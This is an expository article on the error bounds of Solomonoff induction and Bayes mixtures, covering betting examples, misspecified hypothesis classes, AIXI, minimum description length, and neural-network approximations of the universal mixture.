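A predictor designed for one source in the class M can have a lower expected loss on that source than the mixture predictor. Hutter proved that it must then have a higher expected loss on some other source in M, which makes the mixture predictor Pareto-optimal. This is because the average of a predictor's expected losses over the sources, weighted by their prior weights, equals its expected loss under ξ, which the mixture predictor minimises by definition.

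Hutter calls this form of optimality a minimal demand. It holds for every choice of positive weights, so it doesn't help in choosing them. It also allows very unequal trade-offs. A predictor whose loss is one unit higher than the mixture's on a source of weight 1/2 might have a loss up to 512 units lower on a source of weight 1/1,024.

### A betting game with two dice

Hutter uses a game to show how large the constants are in practice. A dealer has two dice, one with four white faces and two black, the other with two white and four black. In each round the dealer picks a die by a fixed rule, for instance according to the digits of π, and throws it. The player stakes $3 on a colour and gets back $5 if it comes up. A player who knows the rule wins two rounds in three and makes an average profit of 33 cents a round.

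A player who does not know the rule can bet on the colour that ξ considers more probable. Theorem 2 implies that this player's expected total profit is positive once

n > 2 · range · (2 · maximum − average) / average² · D

where the range of profits per round is $5, the maximum is $2 and the average is the informed player's 33 cents. The factor in front of D is 330. With Solomonoff's weights, D is at most K(μ)·ln 2, so the player is ahead after about 330·ln 2·K(μ) rounds, or 229 rounds for each bit in the shortest program for the source.

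If that program is 10 bits long, the threshold is 2,287 rounds. By then the informed player has lost about 762 bets, and by Theorem 2 the uninformed player has lost at most about 152 more. That total is just under the roughly 915 losses at which a player breaks even. The true threshold may be lower, since the calculation gives only an upper limit.

Hutter explains the size of the factor by describing the average profit as a weak signal in strong noise. The range of profits is 15 times the average, and detecting a signal that faint takes on the order of 15² = 225 repetitions per bit. He admits he has no argument for treating the average profit as the signal.

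### Bounds that hold for every sequence

Prediction with expert advice is a separate line of research that makes no assumption about how the sequence arises. A set of experts each make a prediction at every step, and an algorithm combines them, giving more weight to experts that have done well. The aim is to lose little more than the best expert in hindsight. In 1997 Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a bound for binary sequences that resembles Hutter's. If the best of N experts loses L, the algorithm loses at most

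L + 2.8 ln N + 4√(L ln N)

With 1,024 experts and L = 100, the extra loss is at most 124.7, compared with 66.5 from the looser form of Theorem 2. Others later improved the constants. A bound by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, ln N + √(2L ln N), gives 44.2, but the algorithm must be given an upper limit on L in advance, and that limit replaces L in the formula.

The expert bounds hold for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. An adversary can make any deterministic predictor wrong at every step, so these algorithms output a number between 0 and 1, which they can use as the probability of guessing 1. If no expert does well, matching the best one still gives poor predictions. Hutter's bound compares the mixture predictor with the best possible predictor for the source, but it holds only in expectation and only for sources in M.

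### Very large losses and late ones

Theorem 2 assumes losses between 0 and 1. For losses between 0 and C, dividing by C and applying the theorem gives

regret ≤ C·D + √(4LCD + C²D²)

If every loss is multiplied by C, so is the limit on the regret. If only the worst outcome's loss increases, the limit still grows almost as much. With 1,024 hypotheses and L = 100, raising the maximum loss from 1 to 1,000 raises the limit from 60 to 14,060, enough for 14 losses of the maximum size. That may be acceptable for a wealthy gambler, but not for someone whom a single such loss would ruin.

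A limit on the total extra loss, like the limit on forecast errors, does not determine when the losses come. Suppose a shipowner decides each day whether to send out a ship. Keeping it in port costs 1. Sending it out costs nothing on a calm day and 1,000 in a storm. The owner has 1,024 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses about the weather. All of them predict calm for the first million days, but only the true one predicts a storm the day after. The expected loss from sailing that day under ξ is 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98, which is less than the cost of staying in port. The owner therefore sends the ship out and loses 1,000, although every forecast for the previous million days was correct.

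The owner did take the size of the possible loss into account. With a weight of 1/500 on the storm, the owner would have kept the ship in port. But how well this protects the owner depends on the weights, and the regret of 999 is well within the total of 13,865 that the bound allows. The bound permits at most thirteen regrets of this size, and it doesn't prevent the first from coming on day 1,000,001.

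A long run of good forecasts need not reduce the loss that is still possible. The same proof applies to the rest of the sequence if we treat the current weights as new prior weights, so the expected relative entropy still to come is at most ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's current weight. The day before the storm, this bound is still 6.93, as it was on the first day, because data that all hypotheses predict equally well leave their weights unchanged.

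For Solomonoff induction, Chernov and Hutter's *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2005) bounds the loss remaining after an observed string x by a form of the complexity of μ given x, plus a term related to the randomness of x. The remaining loss thus depends on how much information x contains about the source rather than on how long the predictor has been running.

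Delayed feedback can increase the extra loss, because a predictor that gets each symbol d steps late can repeat a mistake before receiving the symbol that reveals it. Hutter expected the bounds to hold for delayed feedback with d·D in place of D, but did not prove this.

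## What the bounds guarantee for Solomonoff induction, AIXI and trained models

With Solomonoff's weights, 2^(−K(ν)), the cap ln(1/w_μ) on the expected total relative entropy becomes K(μ)·ln 2. Each bit in the shortest program for the true source raises this cap by about 0.69. The cap is 13.9 for a source with a 20-bit program and 693 for one with a 1,000-bit program. If the informed predictor loses 100 on the 1,000-bit source, the mixture predictor can lose up to 1,564 more under the loss bound.

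### Uncomputable predictions and the choice of machine

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictions exactly, but one can produce estimates that converge to them. A later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can avoid this by approaching the predictions steadily from below. Suppose a program could. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program confirms that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half, writing a 0, and repeating. The confirmation must always come, because the predictor learns every computable sequence, including one that ends in an endless run of 1s. The sequence we build is also computable, but the predictor gives every 0 in it a probability below one half and so never learns it, which is a contradiction.

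Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it never learns. Computable predictors with proven bounds exist for narrower classes of sequences. For example, *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for highly repetitive sequences. It makes on the order of m·log n mistakes in n symbols, where m is the size of the smallest straight-line program (a kind of compressed description) that produces the sequence.

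Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. A program for one machine will run on another if a compiler precedes it, so changing machines changes K(μ) by at most the compiler's length. With a 1,000-bit compiler, the cap can shift by as much as 693. The shift doesn't depend on the sequence's length, but there is no limit on how long the compiler may have to be. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) notes that a bad enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

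Hutter argues that 2^(−K(ν)) is nevertheless the best choice of weights. Every bound improves as the true hypothesis's weight rises, but the weights can't sum to more than one, so raising some means lowering others. If a short program can approximate another set of weights v_ν from below, it yields a code that describes each hypothesis ν in about log₂(1/v_ν) bits, so K(ν) can exceed that number only by a constant. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) therefore give bounds at most a constant worse than those from v, for every hypothesis at once.

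The argument compares only simple sets of weights over hypotheses that are already semicomputable. Hutter concedes that it is "more of a bootstrap argument" for Occam's razor, because it partly builds in the preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg goes further and argues that convergence follows from dominance, which any positive weights provide, so the theorem gives no separate reason to prefer simple hypotheses.

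### Sequences that are only partly predictable

The bound depends on K(μ), the complexity of the whole source, even if only some of the symbols matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. A short program may compute the labels, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex, and K(μ) includes that complexity.

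A simpler case is a sequence in which every second bit is 0 and the others are arbitrary. If the others are coin tosses, the source has a short program and the usual bound applies. If they follow no computable distribution, the true source lies outside the class the bound covers. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that even then, the probability Solomonoff induction gives to the wrong value of a predictable bit tends to zero. Hutter had asked whether these probabilities also have a finite sum.

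Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that for some computable patterns the sum has no fixed upper bound. For infinitely many strings that obey such a pattern, the sum is at least of order log N/(log log N)², where N is the string's length. The proof treats prediction as a game against the universal mixture, in which a player bets that the pattern will break after particular strings. The mixture must give these bets a fixed share of its probability because it dominates every semicomputable hypothesis. It can reduce a bet's effect by moving more probability to the string where the bet lies, but its total probability is at most one. The player therefore bets on strings to which the mixture has given little probability.

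The growth is very slow, and the sum of the squared errors stays bounded. For a pattern with a k-bit program, however, the proven bound on that sum grows exponentially with k. The bound is much better for classification, where a learner sees an input and predicts its label. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the sum of squared errors is at most of order k³, up to logarithmic factors, however complex the inputs are.

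### When the true source is outside the class

The cap rises only slightly if μ is outside the class but close to a hypothesis in it. Hutter shows that if the total relative entropy from μ to a hypothesis with weight w never exceeds c, the cap is ln(1/w) + c. For example, suppose the chance of rain is 0.5 for the first ten days and 0.1 from then on. The dry hypothesis is wrong only for those ten days, each of which adds 0.51 to the relative entropy, so the cap rises by 5.1.

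The cap may even fall. If a fair coin toss at the start chooses between two of 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the true distribution is the average of the two. The mixture gives every string at least 1/512 of its probability under this average, so the cap is 6.24 instead of 6.93.

The guarantee fails if the gap keeps growing. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.2 every day, but the class contains only the dry hypothesis (0.1) and the wet one (0.5). The dry hypothesis is closer in relative entropy, at 0.044 a day against 0.193, so nearly all the weight moves to it and the forecast settles near 0.1. The walker then chooses sunglasses, with an expected loss of 0.20 a day, over the umbrella, with an expected loss of 0.14, so the regret grows by 0.06 a day forever. A walker who believed the wet hypothesis would take the umbrella every day and do better, even though that hypothesis fits the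 data worse.

A log-loss guarantee still holds for any sequence. The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of each hypothesis ν by at most ln(1/w_ν), because dominance holds for every string. But as in the walker's case, a predictor can have low log loss relative to the class and still make bad decisions.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen published a more troubling case in 2017. They simulated regression problems in which about half of the data points had no noise, but every hypothesis in the class had the same noise level at all points. The best regression function in the class was simple, but the Bayesian weights moved to more and more complicated ones as the data grew. An average of several bad hypotheses can have a lower log loss than any single hypothesis in the class, so the weights can stay on bad hypotheses even when the class contains a good one.

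Their remedy is to raise each hypothesis's probability of the data to a power below one, called the learning rate, before updating the weights. With a learning rate of one half, five sunny days would raise the dry hypothesis's weight from 0.5 to 0.81 instead of 0.95. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate from the data. It picks the rate at which a hypothesis drawn at random according to the weights would have predicted well, so good predictions that come only from averaging the hypotheses don't count. In their simulations this largely solved the problem, but learning was slower when the class was right.

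### When actions change the observations

AIXI's observations depend on its actions, but part of the convergence theorem still applies. For a fixed policy, each environment determines a probability for every history of actions and observations, and the mixture over environments still dominates the true environment with weight w_μ. AIXI's forecasts of what it will observe after the actions it actually takes therefore converge, and the bound is still ln(1/w_μ). The theorem does not cover forecasts of what would have followed other actions.

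Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. Under the first hypothesis, the right lever gives a reward of 1 per pull. Under the second, it gives nothing, and after one pull of it neither lever ever gives a reward again. An agent that gives the first hypothesis a weight of 0.4 expects 0.4 per step from the right lever and 0.5 from the left, so it always pulls the left. Both hypotheses make the same predictions for the left lever, so every forecast is perfect and the total relative entropy is zero. But if the first hypothesis is true, the agent gets 0.5 less reward at every step than it could, and it never learns that the right lever is better.

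A longer horizon doesn't help, because it increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally. It would help if the mistake were reversible. If the second hypothesis said only that the right lever gives no reward, the agent would lose at most 0.5 by testing it once, and would do so even with a weight of 0.001 on the first hypothesis if its horizon exceeded 999 steps.

In 2002, Hutter called a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the horizon grows. He proved that if any such policy exists, the policy that maximizes expected reward under the Bayes mixture is also self-optimizing. Such a policy exists, for instance, for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get back to any state. None exists for the two levers with the trap, since no policy does well under both hypotheses,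 or for the class of all computable environments, which contains many such traps.

The choice of universal machine also matters much more for AIXI than for prediction. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it for as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen threshold. This prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. AIXI never deviates, so it never gets the evidence that could show this environment is not the real one. In sequence prediction, the predictor sees the data whatever it predicts, and a bad machine adds only a constant to the bound.

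Leike and Hutter also showed that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. Pareto optimality was already a minimal requirement for prediction, and for AIXI it does not rule out any policy.

### Using one hypothesis instead of the average

Averaging over a large class takes a lot of computation, so a predictor might use only the hypothesis with the highest product of prior weight and the probability it assigns to the data. With weights 2^(−K(ν)), this hypothesis gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data, so the method is called minimum description length (MDL). Jan Poland and Hutter proved in 2005 that MDL predictions also converge to the true probabilities. But their bound on the total squared error is of order 1/w_μ instead of ln(1/w_μ), and they showed that the bound can't be much better in general, even for classes of biased coins.

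MDL can make many more errors than the mixture predictor when the sequences are deterministic. Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted sequences. One consists only of 0s, and each of the others contains a single 1, at a different one of the first 1,023 positions. The sequence of 0s is true. If MDL breaks ties in favour of the sequence whose 1 comes next, it predicts a 1 at each of the first 1,023 steps and is wrong every time. The mixture's probability of a 1 is 1/1,024 at the first step and doesn't reach 1/2 until step 1,023, so the mixture predictor makes at most one error.

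### Trained networks

Training a neural network to predict sequences can also approximate a Bayes mixture. For each training sequence, the trainer draws a source ν with probability w_ν and then draws the sequence from ν. The network receives no label for the source, so the training sequences as a whole follow the mixture ξ. If the network assigns probabilities ρ, its average log loss is

entropy of ξ + relative entropy from ξ to ρ

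The first term doesn't depend on the network, and the second is zero only when ρ equals ξ. A network perfectly trained on equal numbers of dry and wet weather records would first predict a 0.3 chance of rain, then lower it to 0.12 after five sunny days. Its parameters would stay fixed, so all of this learning would come from how it processes its input.

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied this idea to Solomonoff induction by training networks on the output of programs with limited length and running time. In a 2026 paper in *Entropy*, Tim Genewein and colleagues related the approach to data compression and stressed that the theory still had to be extended to imperfect training.

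Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, took up that problem. They suppose that the relative entropy from ξ to ρ is at most η bits, which means that the network's average log loss per training sequence is within η bits of the minimum. For a source μ, the expected total squared distance between the network's predictions and the true probabilities is then at most

1.10 · (log₂(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ)

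The second term can be huge for a rare source. With w_μ = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and η = 0.01:

| Predictor and measure | Upper limit on total squared distance |
|---|---|
| Exact mixture, on the rare source | 13.9 |
| Approximate predictor, on the rare source | 11,520 |
| Approximate predictor's excess over the mixture, averaged over all sources | 0.007 |

A second theorem in the same paper lowers the middle figure to about 7,920, but no proof could bring it close to 13.9. To see why, take 2²⁰ equally weighted sources, each of which produces its own 20-bit string and then only 0s. After 20 bits the exact mixture has identified the source and predicts perfectly. Now alter the predictor so that after one particular string it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 steps. Only one training sequence in a million begins with that string, and each altered step adds at most one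 bit of log loss, so the expected total loss rises by just under 0.01 bits. But on the source that produces the string, each altered step adds 0.5 to the squared distance, or 5,242 in all. Someone who followed these forecasts by tossing a coin at each altered step would make about 5,242 errors, while the mixture predictor makes at most 20.

Li and Teng call this a rare-prefix construction. For Solomonoff's mixture, they prove that infinitely many sources allow errors of order η·2^K(μ). An approximation that is very good on average can therefore have error that grows exponentially with the source's complexity K(μ), while the bound on the exact mixture's error grows only linearly.

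Errors on a rare source add little to the average error. Li and Teng show that the approximate predictor's average squared error equals the mixture's plus the squared distance between the two predictors, which is at most η·ln 2. In the example, the 5,242 becomes 0.005 when averaged over all 2²⁰ sources. Such a failure could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark that averages over many tasks.

Giving a rare task more training weight lowers the limit on its error. If the rare source supplies a tenth of the training sequences, and the network again comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, the limit for that source falls from 7,920 to 3.2. The change has little effect on the other tasks. Averaged over the original sources, the squared error is at most 0.17 above that of the original mixture. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add targeted or synthetic data for important tasks that are rare in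 the original data.

These guarantees require a very good approximation, because η is a total over the whole sequence. A network whose log loss is 0.001 bits per symbol above the minimum has η = 10 after 10,000 symbols. For a source with weight 2⁻²⁰, the bound on the total squared distance is then in the millions. This bound is uninformative, because the squared distance at one step is never more than 2, so the total can't exceed 20,000 anyway.

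Changing the reference machine also weakens the bound more than it does for the exact mixture. If translating between two machines takes c bits, the bound on the average excess under the second machine's weights includes a term of order 4^c·η. For c = 20 and η = 0.01, 4^c·η is about 11 billion.

A network trained on a finite sample may give probability zero to something the sample did not contain, which makes the relative entropy infinite. Li and Teng therefore also measure the approximation by squared distance. The average guarantee still holds under that measure, and the part of the error due to the limited sample shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The result applies only to test sequences of the same length as the training sequences.
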